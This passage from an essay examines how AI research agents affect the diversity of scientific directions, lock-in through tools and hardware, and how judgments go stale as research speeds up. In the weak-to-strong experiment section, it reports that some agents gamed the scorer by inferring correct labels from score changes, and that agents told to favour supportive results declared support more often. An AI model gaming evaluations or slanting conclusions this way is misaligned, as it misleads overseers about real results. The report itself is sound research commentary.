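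Both results can be true, because reasoning models may differ more than chat models do and still propose similar hypotheses. The settings also differed. Bisht and colleagues ran many of their models at low reasoning effort, which may have made the models' answers more alike.

Even with wider variety, all 26 models proposed null hypotheses, which state that an effect or relationship is absent, less often than the human authors did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from a literature in which null results are scarce. If they are right, adding more models trained on the same literature will not correct this.

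Selection can also remove variety that models have produced. In the same study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas based on their own papers. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. A judge trained on such ratings could learn the same preference and pass over the unusual ideas that reasoning models generate.

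### Diverse methods for a fixed question

AI agents may also vary more in how they study a question than in which question they choose. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They compared the agents with 20 of the 73 human teams that had already analyzed the same data.

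Claude Code produced an average of 53 statistical estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones. Two analyses by Claude Code typically had a similarity of about 0.45, based on the share of methodological choices they had in common, and two human analyses were about as similar. Two Codex analyses typically had a similarity of 0.70, so Codex's analyses were much more alike than the human teams', even though it produced about as many. The two agents' analyses also resembled each other more than they resembled the human ones.

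Claude Code's result is good evidence that copies of one model can use different methods. But people chose the single question in advance, so the result provides little evidence about whether the copies would choose different problems.

An instruction given to every copy can also align their conclusions, even when their analyses differ. When the researchers in the experiment told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that declared support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, though Claude Code's estimates barely changed. The number of Codex runs that declared support rose only from 3 to 5.

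### Nine agents on one alignment problem

An experiment at Anthropic tested the effect of variety on research results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This mirrors the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

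PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. They then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which each proposed ideas, ran experiments, submitted predictions for scoring, and could read the others' shared findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or weighting training examples differently. Within five days and 800 total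 agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000.

A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions. To track variety, the researchers had a model sort every idea into one of eleven method families, including self-training, data filtering and combining several models, and calculated the entropy of the agents' distribution across these families. For nine agents, entropy is 3.17 bits if each works in a different family and zero if all work in the same one. The undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. They improved more slowly, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts their final PGR at almost triple the human baseline, or just under 0.69.

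This is the most direct evidence that sharing a judgment can slow research, since both teams used the same model and only their starting directions differed. But the experiment compares only two teams, and agents within a team learned from each other, so the nine agents are not nine independent tests. The comparison with human researchers is weaker still, because they tuned known methods, while the agents had far more hours to search for new ones.

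Agents could have their work scored as many times as they liked, so they could keep whichever random variation happened to do well on the test data. Some worked out correct labels from changes in their scores. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that cheated. The best method transferred to other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

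Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' leading ideas in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This idea is described in Anthropic's summary as the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post it had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method apparently wasn't tested in production. The researchers suspect that their way of extracting the larger model's preferences was too simple. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them. Assigning the agents different directions does not prevent this, because all nine still tested their ideas on the same two small models and the same data.

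Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may need variety more than research taste, since they can use cheap experiments to find good directions without having to predict them. That is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours and returns a clear score. When each result takes years, a team cannot try every family of methods, so it needs judgment to choose among them.

### When the same advice suits everyone

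Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to study when shared advice helps. In it, 100 researchers each have a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain data source. A strategy's payoff is the average contribution of its decisions, and each decision's contribution depends on up to nine other decisions. In each round, a researcher can copy a more successful neighbor, change one decision within their own expertise or ask an AI system for advice. The advice covers ten decisions, and researchers accept it only if it improves their payoff.

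The first AI system advises everyone to copy the ten decisions of the most successful researcher. This reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. It raised the average payoff when researchers asked for advice only some of the time and the problem divided cleanly, meaning that at least 80% of the dependencies fell within the AI's ten decisions or within the other ten. When 70% or less did, the advice helped little at best and did harm when researchers relied on it heavily.

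Suppose one training method has a payoff of 10 in a laboratory with plentiful data and 3 in a laboratory with little, while another has a payoff of 6 in both. The leading laboratory has plentiful data and uses the first method. A small laboratory with little data that follows the leader's example gets 3 instead of 6 and loses a round in which it could have explored. Even when following the leader helps, everyone may settle on the leader's strategy before anyone finds a better one. Communities with narrow expertise kept some of the early gains, but in communities with broad expertise those gains often turned into losses.

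Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two remedies. With randomized advice, the recipient copies a researcher drawn at random from the top tenth instead of the single best. This kept more strategies in use, but helped only when the problem divided cleanly into separate parts, because a strategy from another good laboratory can suit the recipient as badly as one from the best. Personalized advice identifies the one change among the ten decisions that would most improve the recipient's strategy. It helped across a much wider range of problems, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased the variety of strategies. Randomized advice did slightly better only when the two sets of decisions were completely independent, so that the recipient's situation did not matter.

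A further test supports this explanation. The researchers still had each recipient copy all ten decisions from someone else, but chose the source that would work best for that recipient. This did much better than copying the overall leader.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the personalized adviser knows the true payoff of every change it considers, which no real adviser does. A version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse, but a real system might also misunderstand a laboratory's situation. On the other hand, the simulated researchers recognize bad advice immediately, so the model probably understates the harm uniform advice can do.

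The citation judge built by Tong and colleagues takes only titles and abstracts as input, so it would rank two proposals in the same order for every laboratory. A developer could tailor such a judge to a laboratory by adding details of its skills, data and equipment to the input, but would then need records of past outcomes that include those details.

### When concentration is efficient

Agreement is useful when the favored direction can still use more people. In the Kitcher example, suppose the problem is harder, so that each researcher in a workable direction has only a 2% chance of solving it. Putting all 20 researchers in A now gives a 19.9% chance of success, compared with 18.1% for 12 in A and 8 in B. Each attempt is so unlikely to succeed that 20 people are too few to crowd A, so moving any of them to B lowers the overall chance of success.

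Similarly, in the simulation, when the problem divided cleanly into parts, uniform advice greatly reduced variety but still improved results, because it spread good practices that suited nearly everyone. Low variety therefore doesn't by itself show that a field is allocating effort badly. That depends on whether one more project would add more in the popular direction or in a neglected one.

Whether to concentrate work or spread it out depends on how many projects there are. If 10,000 agents worked on the harder problem, they would use up almost all the useful attempts in A, and it would again make sense to send some to B. Cheap AI agents therefore make it more valuable to spread work out, even where a small group of people would have been right to concentrate.

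### Assigning different directions

Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that the assignments should be loose, because the agents did well with vague starting points that they could interpret as results came in. In earlier trials, a model wrote many specific ideas in advance. These were heavily skewed towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded reasonable also failed after the agents had committed computing power to them.

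A more systematic method is to penalize a proposal for resembling those already assigned. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, generate several directions for each researcher and choose the direction d with the highest value of

A(r, d) − λ × (greatest similarity to any direction already chosen)

Here A(r, d) measures how well direction d suits researcher r, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier choice scores 0.62. A direction with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.65, so the method chooses the second one.

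For 95 AI researchers, the penalty lowered the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbor from 0.663 to 0.608, while keeping 99.9% of the fit. The fit matters because a direction written for one researcher tends to suit others less well. In a pilot with 24 researchers, the average fit fell from 0.765 to 0.594 when Xu and colleagues scored directions against researchers they weren't written for.

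The penalty works only among proposals available to one system. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI agents would record each hypothesis before testing it. Developers could then see which ideas other agents had already tried, including the failures that journals rarely publish, and train new agents to propose something different.

In Xu and colleagues' study, a language model scored the fit, and nobody carried out the projects. Outcomes may also be just as correlated when the descriptions are less similar, because two proposals with different wording and methods can both fail if they depend on the same faulty dataset. Developers who want independent attempts therefore need to vary the data and test conditions as well as the ideas.

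## How tools, benchmarks and hardware favour the directions already chosen

Research agents with different ideas can still end up working in the same direction, because some ideas are much easier to test than others. In a popular direction, earlier teams have already written the software, collected the data and bought the machines. This advantage, called lock-in, can make a direction look better than its rivals when people have only worked on it for longer.

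### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns if each adoption makes it more attractive to the next user. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that small chance events can then commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best. He had already set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In this model, people choose in turn between two technologies, and each takes the one that benefits them most at that moment. Half naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other.

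In research, each earlier project in a direction might add one point (an invented number) to the payoff of choosing that direction, because it leaves behind code, data or trained people. Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier projects in directions A and B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Team suited to A | 10 + n_A | 6.5 + n_B |
| Team suited to B | 6.5 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

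At first, every team chooses the direction that suits it. Once A leads by four projects, even a team suited to B gets more from A, so every later team chooses A. The same applies if B leads by four. If the two kinds of team arrive in random order, one direction takes over after 16 teams on average, and A and B are equally likely to be the one that does.

The winner can also be the worse direction. Suppose all teams are alike and choose in turn. A gives the next team a payoff of 10 + n_A and B gives 9 + 2n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of teams that have already chosen each direction. The first team chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second team, and nobody ever tries B. Ten teams earn 145 points in total, but would have earned 180 if they had all chosen B. At the start, a subsidy of just over 1 point to the first team would have been enough to establish B. After ten projects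 in A, a funder would have to subsidise six teams with just over 36 points in total.

These results depend on payoffs continuing to rise with adoption. If popularity lowers payoffs, for example through crowding, teams move to the less popular direction and both survive. Arthur adds that two technologies can coexist if the benefits of adoption level off. Payoffs in a research direction may rise at some stages and fall at others, because its tools improve while its easy results run out.

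### Two equal directions with unequal shares

Early luck can matter even if nobody compares payoffs. In Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Similarly, suppose a research field starts with one project in each of two equally good directions, and each new team copies the direction of a randomly chosen earlier project.

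The first new team is equally likely to choose A or B. If it chooses A, there are two projects in A and one in B, so the second team chooses A with probability 2/3. If it does, the third team chooses A with probability 3/4. The probability that all three choose A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two choices of A and one of B can occur in three orders, each with probability 1/12, so the probability of that split is also 1/4.

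| Projects in A and B after three new teams | Copying earlier projects | Tossing a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 and 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 and 4 | 25% | 12.5% |

With 100 projects, every split from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1 is still equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one direction has at least 80 of them. If coin tosses decided each project's direction, this would almost never happen. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the general result that each direction's share settles over time and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

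The outcome changes if each project also helps the other direction a little. Pemantle describes a version of the urn in which each draw adds balls of both colours. The shares then always return to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

But the return to balance can be extremely slow. If each draw adds α balls of the colour drawn and β of the other, the average imbalance shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−2β/(α+β)), where T is the total number of balls. With α = 10 and β = 1, the imbalance halves each time the total grows about 45-fold. With α = 1,000 and β = 1, the total must grow by a factor of about 10^150 to halve the imbalance. Software that both directions can use therefore does little to restore the balance unless it helps the neglected direction nearly as much as the popular one.

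### Ideas that waited for suitable chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual method of training them, by the 1960s and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but by her count wide acceptance took about three more decades.

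The processors of the time were part of the reason. A central processing unit (CPU) can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but it must move data to and from memory. Neural networks mainly multiply large tables of numbers, so training one with many layers used up the available memory bandwidth. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

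Most of the specialised machines that engineers built for AI in the 1980s suited programs that reasoned with logical rules. The favoured programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited these programs and made neural networks awkward to write. A judge trained on results from that period would have seen rule-based AI succeed more often, partly because researchers had better tools for it.

Hooker probably gives hardware too much credit, since the 2012 ImageNet winner also depended on plentiful data and dropout. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

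Chips designed for neural networks can create the same problem for newer ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts better than convolutional networks do. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which typically refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token at a time.

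A method that needs fewer operations can still be slower if the chip doesn't suit it. Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as the established one, but uses only 5% of a chip's capacity while the established method uses 50%. The new method then takes five times as long. A funder who compares results for the same spending on chips will reject it, although it could be twice as fast as the established method on a suitable chip.

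Researchers have some influence over chips too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. This has partly worked for methods that shrink neural networks by removing individual parameters. When Hooker wrote, most chips could not benefit from the missing parameters, but the first that could were already on sale. Those chips were a safe investment because they improved networks that companies already used. Hooker reports that a new chip is worth developing only if it will be used for more than three years, so manufacturers have much less reason to support an untested research direction.

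### Familiar benchmarks and available data

Benchmarks also have increasing returns. A team that tests a method on a familiar benchmark can copy the scores of, say, 20 earlier methods from published papers. If the benchmark is new, the team may have to run all 20 itself. Each team that uses the familiar benchmark adds another score for later teams to compare against, so the benchmark can stay popular even if a newer one measures the goal better.

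The choice of tasks can then decide which method wins, and researchers call this a benchmark lottery by analogy with hardware. Suppose two methods have these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of tasks 1 and 2 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 80 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 73.3 |
| Method Y | 75 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 76.7 |

If the field's usual benchmark contains only the first two tasks, X wins and attracts further work, whereas Y wins if the benchmark contains all three. A judge trained on the first benchmark would learn to prefer methods like X, and its records would contain no evidence that the missing task mattered.

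Data can steer research in the same way. This is called the streetlight effect, after a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Even accurate data can do harm if it covers only one direction and makes that direction look good enough.

Suppose there are five directions, with payoffs of 10, 6, 1, 1 and 1, and five teams that know these values but not which direction has which. Each team makes ten choices and always tries to get the best next result. With no other data, the teams each try a different direction, earn 3.8 points on average, and then all move to the best one. Over the ten choices, each team earns an average of 93.8 points.

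Now suppose a public dataset shows which direction yields 6. The other four yield 3.25 on average, so every team chooses the known direction every time and gets only 60. Data on one of the worst directions would not have this effect, because the teams would still have a reason to try the others.

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI already pulls scientists towards problems with plentiful data and a clear numerical target. Their example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. AI systems can generate candidates to meet a target for a chosen property, such as how well the material conducts ions. But progress may depend more on whether manufacturers can make the material, or on how it behaves where it touches other parts of the battery. Scientists still have to decide which of these problems matters most.

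Data from neglected areas can correct the imbalance. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model learned from unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. Its suggestions for making new compounds of the same kind worked better than those of experienced chemists. A judge trained only on published successes would have missed the useful evidence in those failures about where to search.

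### Which benchmarks research agents choose

Research agents could reinforce these patterns if they prefer benchmarks on which earlier methods did well. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that plan experiments and write papers. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. In this task, a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. They made 20 datasets for the task, at five levels of difficulty.

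The systems had to choose four datasets. For each dataset on offer, they saw only a random five-letter name and a supposed best score by an earlier method, and the order of the datasets changed every time. Luo and colleagues had made up the scores, giving higher ones to easier datasets. The control prompt was the same but left out all mention of the scores, so the systems had no information about difficulty.

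One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, generated 1,000 research ideas in each condition, but only 350 ideas in the main condition and 308 in the control named their datasets. The table shows the distribution of choices in percent.

| Difficulty | Scores shown | Scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1 | 18.0 |
| Moderate | 16.4 | 17.9 |
| Standard | 11.5 | 22.6 |
| Hard | 9.0 | 18.2 |
| Extreme | 15.9 | 23.3 |

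Without scores, the choices were close to the 20% per level expected by chance. Showing the scores more than doubled the share of easy datasets chosen. Since the names and order were random, the scores are the only plausible cause. But the system chose the most difficult datasets more often than those one or two levels easier, so it was not simply preferring the highest available score.

The other system, Agent Laboratory, showed no preference for easy or difficult datasets. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it selected the first four on the list, and removing the scores hardly changed this. The order was random in this experiment, so selecting the first four favoured no particular dataset. In practice, people may list the best-known benchmarks first, in which case it would favour those.

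The study is good evidence that displayed scores can influence an agent's choice, but it does not measure how agents choose among real benchmarks, whose reputations they may know. It tested only two systems, with models from 2025. Luo and colleagues also did not run the experiments proposed in these ideas. If agents behave this way with real benchmarks, their work could raise scores on the easier ones, and the higher scores could attract still more agents. That would be wasteful when a benchmark is close to saturation.

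### How past investment looks like merit

A direction's record reflects both its merit and the past investment in it. Suppose a project's payoff is the merit of its direction plus the quality of its tools. Direction A has merit 4 and tool quality 5, so its projects have a payoff of 9. Direction B has merit 6 and tool quality 1, so its projects have a payoff of 7. A judge trained on these outcomes ranks A first, even though B has more merit.

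That ranking is correct for a team that wants the best result from its next project, but misleading for a funder deciding where to build tools. If the funder spends the equivalent of 12 points to raise B's tools to 5, each later project in B will have a payoff of 11, which is 2 more than a project in A. Six projects will recover the investment, but a judge that predicts the payoff of one project at a time will never recommend it.

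Developers could try to separate merit from investment by recording the tools available to each project. Current records are not enough, because in them A always has good tools and B always has poor ones. Older records may help. If A's projects yielded 5 when its tools were also worth 1, then B was ahead by 2 points with equal tools. This assumes that better tools would help both directions equally. Depletion complicates the comparison, because A's early projects had easier results to find. So does any influence the judge's rankings had on the investment.

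Arthur similarly warns historians that, with increasing returns, a technology that displaced another may have become superior because people adopted it, though people tend to look for reasons it was superior to begin with. He suggests that petrol cars gained their decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Steam might have done as well or better with equal development. Such claims are hard to prove, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed that the winners in well-known cases were inefficient.

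### Whether AI makes switching cheap

AI systems that make software easy to write could weaken lock-in by translating old programs into new languages, adapting a method to another chip, or rerunning earlier methods on a new benchmark. In the first example of increasing returns, suppose AI halves the value of the code and experience that each earlier project leaves behind, because any team can now reproduce them easily. Each earlier project then adds 0.5 points instead of 1, so a direction needs a lead of eight projects to take over instead of four. Reaching that lead takes 64 teams on average instead of 16.

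A direction that is far ahead is harder to displace. If A leads by 100 projects, a team suited to B will choose B again only if the value of each earlier project falls below 0.035 points. Cheap software would therefore do more to preserve alternatives in new fields than to revive them in old ones, unless it removes nearly all of the leading direction's advantage.

Hooker notes that programmers often tune kernels so closely to one type of chip that the same method runs much less efficiently on another. Few people can write fast kernels, so AI systems that could do it well would remove a real obstacle. They could also make better use of reconfigurable chips, whose circuits users can change after manufacture. In 2020, even simple programs for these chips were slow and difficult to write. But a better kernel cannot add circuits that a chip lacks, so a method like capsule networks might still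 be at some disadvantage.

Translating an existing program is also easier than building tools for a new direction. The old program can be used to check the translation, since both should give the same output for the same input. A new direction may have no such program, and its researchers may not yet know what the software should do. AI systems may write better code for popular tools, because their training data contains more examples of them. If so, easier programming would help the established direction too.

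Physical equipment does not become cheap in the same way. Hooker cites estimates from before 2020 that developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and that a factory costs about $7 billion. Developing hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. AI may speed up parts of the design work, but companies still have to build and test the result. Bisht and colleagues point out that a single attempt to make a new material can take months, while a computer can check a mathematical proof in seconds.

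If a direction needs $2 million of software and a $50 million chip, free software would cut the starting cost by only about 4%, whereas it would remove almost all of the starting cost for a direction that needs only the software.

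## How faster research shortens the life of a judgment

AI may make software quick to write while making chips and running clinical trials stay slow. Research would then speed up unevenly, and a judge could go out of date sooner even if its developers retrained it as often as before. How much sooner depends on how long the developers wait for the outcomes it learns from.

### Half-life and research time

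The half-life of a research rule is the time it takes to lose half its advantage over chance. The management research test gives a rough example. The judge that Gong and colleagues trained on recent records beat guessing by 33.3 points, while the one whose records ended about five years before the test beat it by 21.7. If the advantage A shrinks by the same proportion every year, then after t years it is

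A(t) = A(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. Solving 21.7 = 33.3 × 2^(−5/h) gives a half-life of about 8.1 years. If the advantage instead shrinks by the same number of points every year, the half-life is 7.2 years.

These figures are only good enough to illustrate the point. With 120 test pitches, the 11.6-point loss has a margin of error of up to about 12.5 points either way, so the true half-life could be under three years, or there could be almost no decay.

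Research time measures age by how much research a field has done. One old-pace year is the amount of research the field used to do in a calendar year. If the field now moves s times as fast, each calendar year contains s old-pace years. A rule with a half-life of eight old-pace years then has a half-life of 8/s calendar years, provided that new research makes it go out of date.

### Why slow feedback does the harm

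Suppose a funder waits L years to learn how a project turned out. The newest outcome in its records comes from a project it chose L years ago. At s times the old pace, the field has since done as much research as it once did in s × L years, so

lag = s × L old-pace years

With a two-year delay and research moving five times as fast, even a newly retrained judge is behind by ten years of research at the old pace. A year after retraining, it is behind by 15.

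If the label delay also falls by a factor of s, the lag is s × (L/s) = L, as before. The field also changes by the same amount between one outcome and the next. With s = 5, a funder that once received 20 outcomes a year would receive 100, while the field would change five times as much in that year. Acceleration therefore harms judgment only where feedback speeds up less than the field does.

More outcomes don't solve the problem. With a fixed two-year delay, the funder would still receive 100 outcomes a year once results from the faster projects began to arrive. It could estimate success rates more precisely, but those rates would still be two years out of date.

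In practice, only part of a delay may shrink. Suppose a two-year delay consists of 18 months of experiments and six months of waiting for reviewers. If only the experiments become five times faster, the delay falls to 0.8 years, but the lag, measured in years of research at the old pace, doubles from two to 5 × 0.8 = 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar bottleneck in programming at Anthropic, where human code review now limits the company's output. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the others.

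### What a fivefold pace would do to the management judge

If the management judge lost 11.6 points over five years of research at the old pace, it would lose the same amount in one year at five times that pace. The table shows the expected accuracy of a judge whose labels take two years to arrive. It uses the half-life of 8.1 years at the old pace and assumes that a judge with no lag is 58.3% accurate.

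| Pace of research | Lag in old-pace years | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2 | 53% |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 49% |
| Five times as fast | 10 | 39% |
| Ten times as fast | 20 | 31% |

This calculation assumes that the loss depends only on how much research is done. Faster research could well speed up the rise in standards that Gong and colleagues blame for the loss. But editors retire and funding rounds close on dates that don't depend on the pace of research. If half the loss depended on elapsed time instead, the loss from a year at the fivefold pace would be about 7 points rather than 11.6.

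The calculation also assumes that additional research changes a field as much as earlier research did. If AI agents mostly repeat one another's work, five times as many papers will bring less than five times as much change. The calculation leaves out sudden breaks and attributes the whole loss to age, although the older judge also had less training data.

### Which outcomes arrive quickly

The next table shows the lag for different kinds of feedback if research becomes five times faster but the delays stay the same. The two-hour figure is the upper limit for a training run in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, and the chip figure is the middle of Hooker's range. The delays for large training runs and clinical trials are round numbers for illustration.

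| Outcome | Delay | Lag at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Small automated training run | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Large training run | 3 months | 15 months |
| 25 citations | 700 days | 9.6 years |
| New chip | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Clinical trial with long follow-up | 5 years | 25 years |

Research agents can start small training runs and read the results without waiting for a person, so the delay in getting those results will probably keep falling. Large runs are harder to shorten, because developers may use faster chips to train a bigger model rather than to train the same model sooner. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly AI systems design the drug and analyze the data.

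AI papers are being cited sooner. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach 25 fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. For the most cited fifth of computer vision papers, the time to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400 between 2010 and 2019. Li and colleagues suggest that preprints and shared code sped up citations generally, and that standard benchmarks helped computer vision by letting other teams reproduce results quickly.

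The most recent averages are probably too low. The comparison includes only papers with at least 25 citations, so it leaves out papers from 2023 that were slower to collect them. This affects the fall during the 2010s less, because papers from that decade had longer to reach 25 citations.

Although citations sped up, they may not have kept pace with the field. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, report that submissions to the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022. If submissions measure the amount of research, the later delay of 700 days, at the 2022 pace, covers as much research as 9.8 years at the 2013 pace. The earlier delay of 1,150 days covers only 3.2 years' worth. By this crude measure, which combines figures from different periods and fields,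 about three times as much research was submitted during the shorter delay.

### When a worse label becomes the better one

Developers can shorten the delay by training on a quicker substitute, such as early citations or the result of a small experiment. These substitutes are less accurate, because early citations are noisy and the ranking of methods can change at larger scales, but they become relatively more attractive as research speeds up.

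Suppose a judge trained on a substitute label keeps a share c of the full advantage and has almost no lag. A judge trained on the final outcome keeps 2^(−sL/h), so the substitute is better when

c > 2^(−sL/h)

With a two-year delay and a half-life of 8.1 old-pace years, the threshold is 84% at the old pace and 42% at five times that pace. A substitute that keeps 60% of the advantage would therefore be the right choice only after the acceleration. Developers would need to keep checking c, because a change in the field can also weaken the relation between early and final results.

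### How much AI has sped up AI research

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to an index Anthropic published. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

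Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Modest rating errors could not explain such a large rise from under 1%, but a consistent bias could make the 26% too high or too low.

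A share of work also differs from a gain in speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Help with the other tasks would raise that figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

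The fivefold example is therefore a hypothetical future case, at least for AI assistance. At less than twice the old pace, the management judge with a two-year delay would lose at most about four points. But Anthropic's estimate compares its research with what it would achieve today without AI, whereas s compares a field's present pace with its pace when people made the training records. More researchers and more computing power also raise s, so s could exceed 2 even if AI assistance alone does not double the pace.

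The pace could keep rising if better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham and colleagues' calculations, described earlier, suggest that this feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, though it appeared to be strengthening. If it became strong enough, s would grow during the label delay, and a lag calculated from today's pace would be too small.

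### Whether younger citations mean shorter-lived knowledge

The age of the papers that researchers cite indirectly measures how quickly earlier work loses its use. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 71,500 NLP papers. The median age of the work these papers cited rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall. About 62% of cited papers were from the previous five years, and 17% were more than ten years old.

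Nguyen and Eger compared about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields. The table gives the average age, in years, of the work cited in four of those fields.

| Field | 2013 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.2 |

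The fall occurred only in AI and a few other fast-moving areas, and it had nearly stopped by 2020. Companies may differ from the field as a whole. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the median citation age in industry-funded AI papers fell consistently from 2018 to 2022, though it describes the causes as uncertain.

Singh and colleagues call the pattern citational amnesia and argue that the focus on recent work may be harmful. Nguyen and Eger reject the idea of a bias specific to NLP. They point out that submissions had grown fivefold, so 2022 contained about five years of research at the 2013 pace. They would therefore expect citations to be younger.

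A simple model supports part of their argument. Suppose researchers are equally likely to cite any earlier paper, however old, and the number of new papers has long grown by a constant percentage each year. The average age of a cited paper is then 1/g, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That is 10.5 years if growth is 10% a year, and 5.5 years if it is 20%, roughly the rate at which the NLP conferences grew. Faster growth can therefore almost halve the average age without any old paper becoming less useful. The average can also level off while a field is still growing, because in this model it changes only when the growth rate does.

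*Citation Amnesia* (2024) found that many fields cite recent work more than the growth in the number of papers would predict, and that this preference is strongest in NLP and machine learning. It leaves open whether the preference is a natural result of becoming a large, active field or a sign that researchers neglect useful older work.

A comparison of two related topics suggests that researchers cite newer work partly because they overlook older work. Evaluation metrics and reward models (models trained to score the output of other models) are both used to assess quality. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 2025 papers on metrics cited work that was 5.0 years old on average, compared with 3.6 years for papers on reward models. It treats the difference as further evidence that newer research overlooks insights from before language models became popular, but also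 as a sign that reward modeling is changing quickly. The citation ages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

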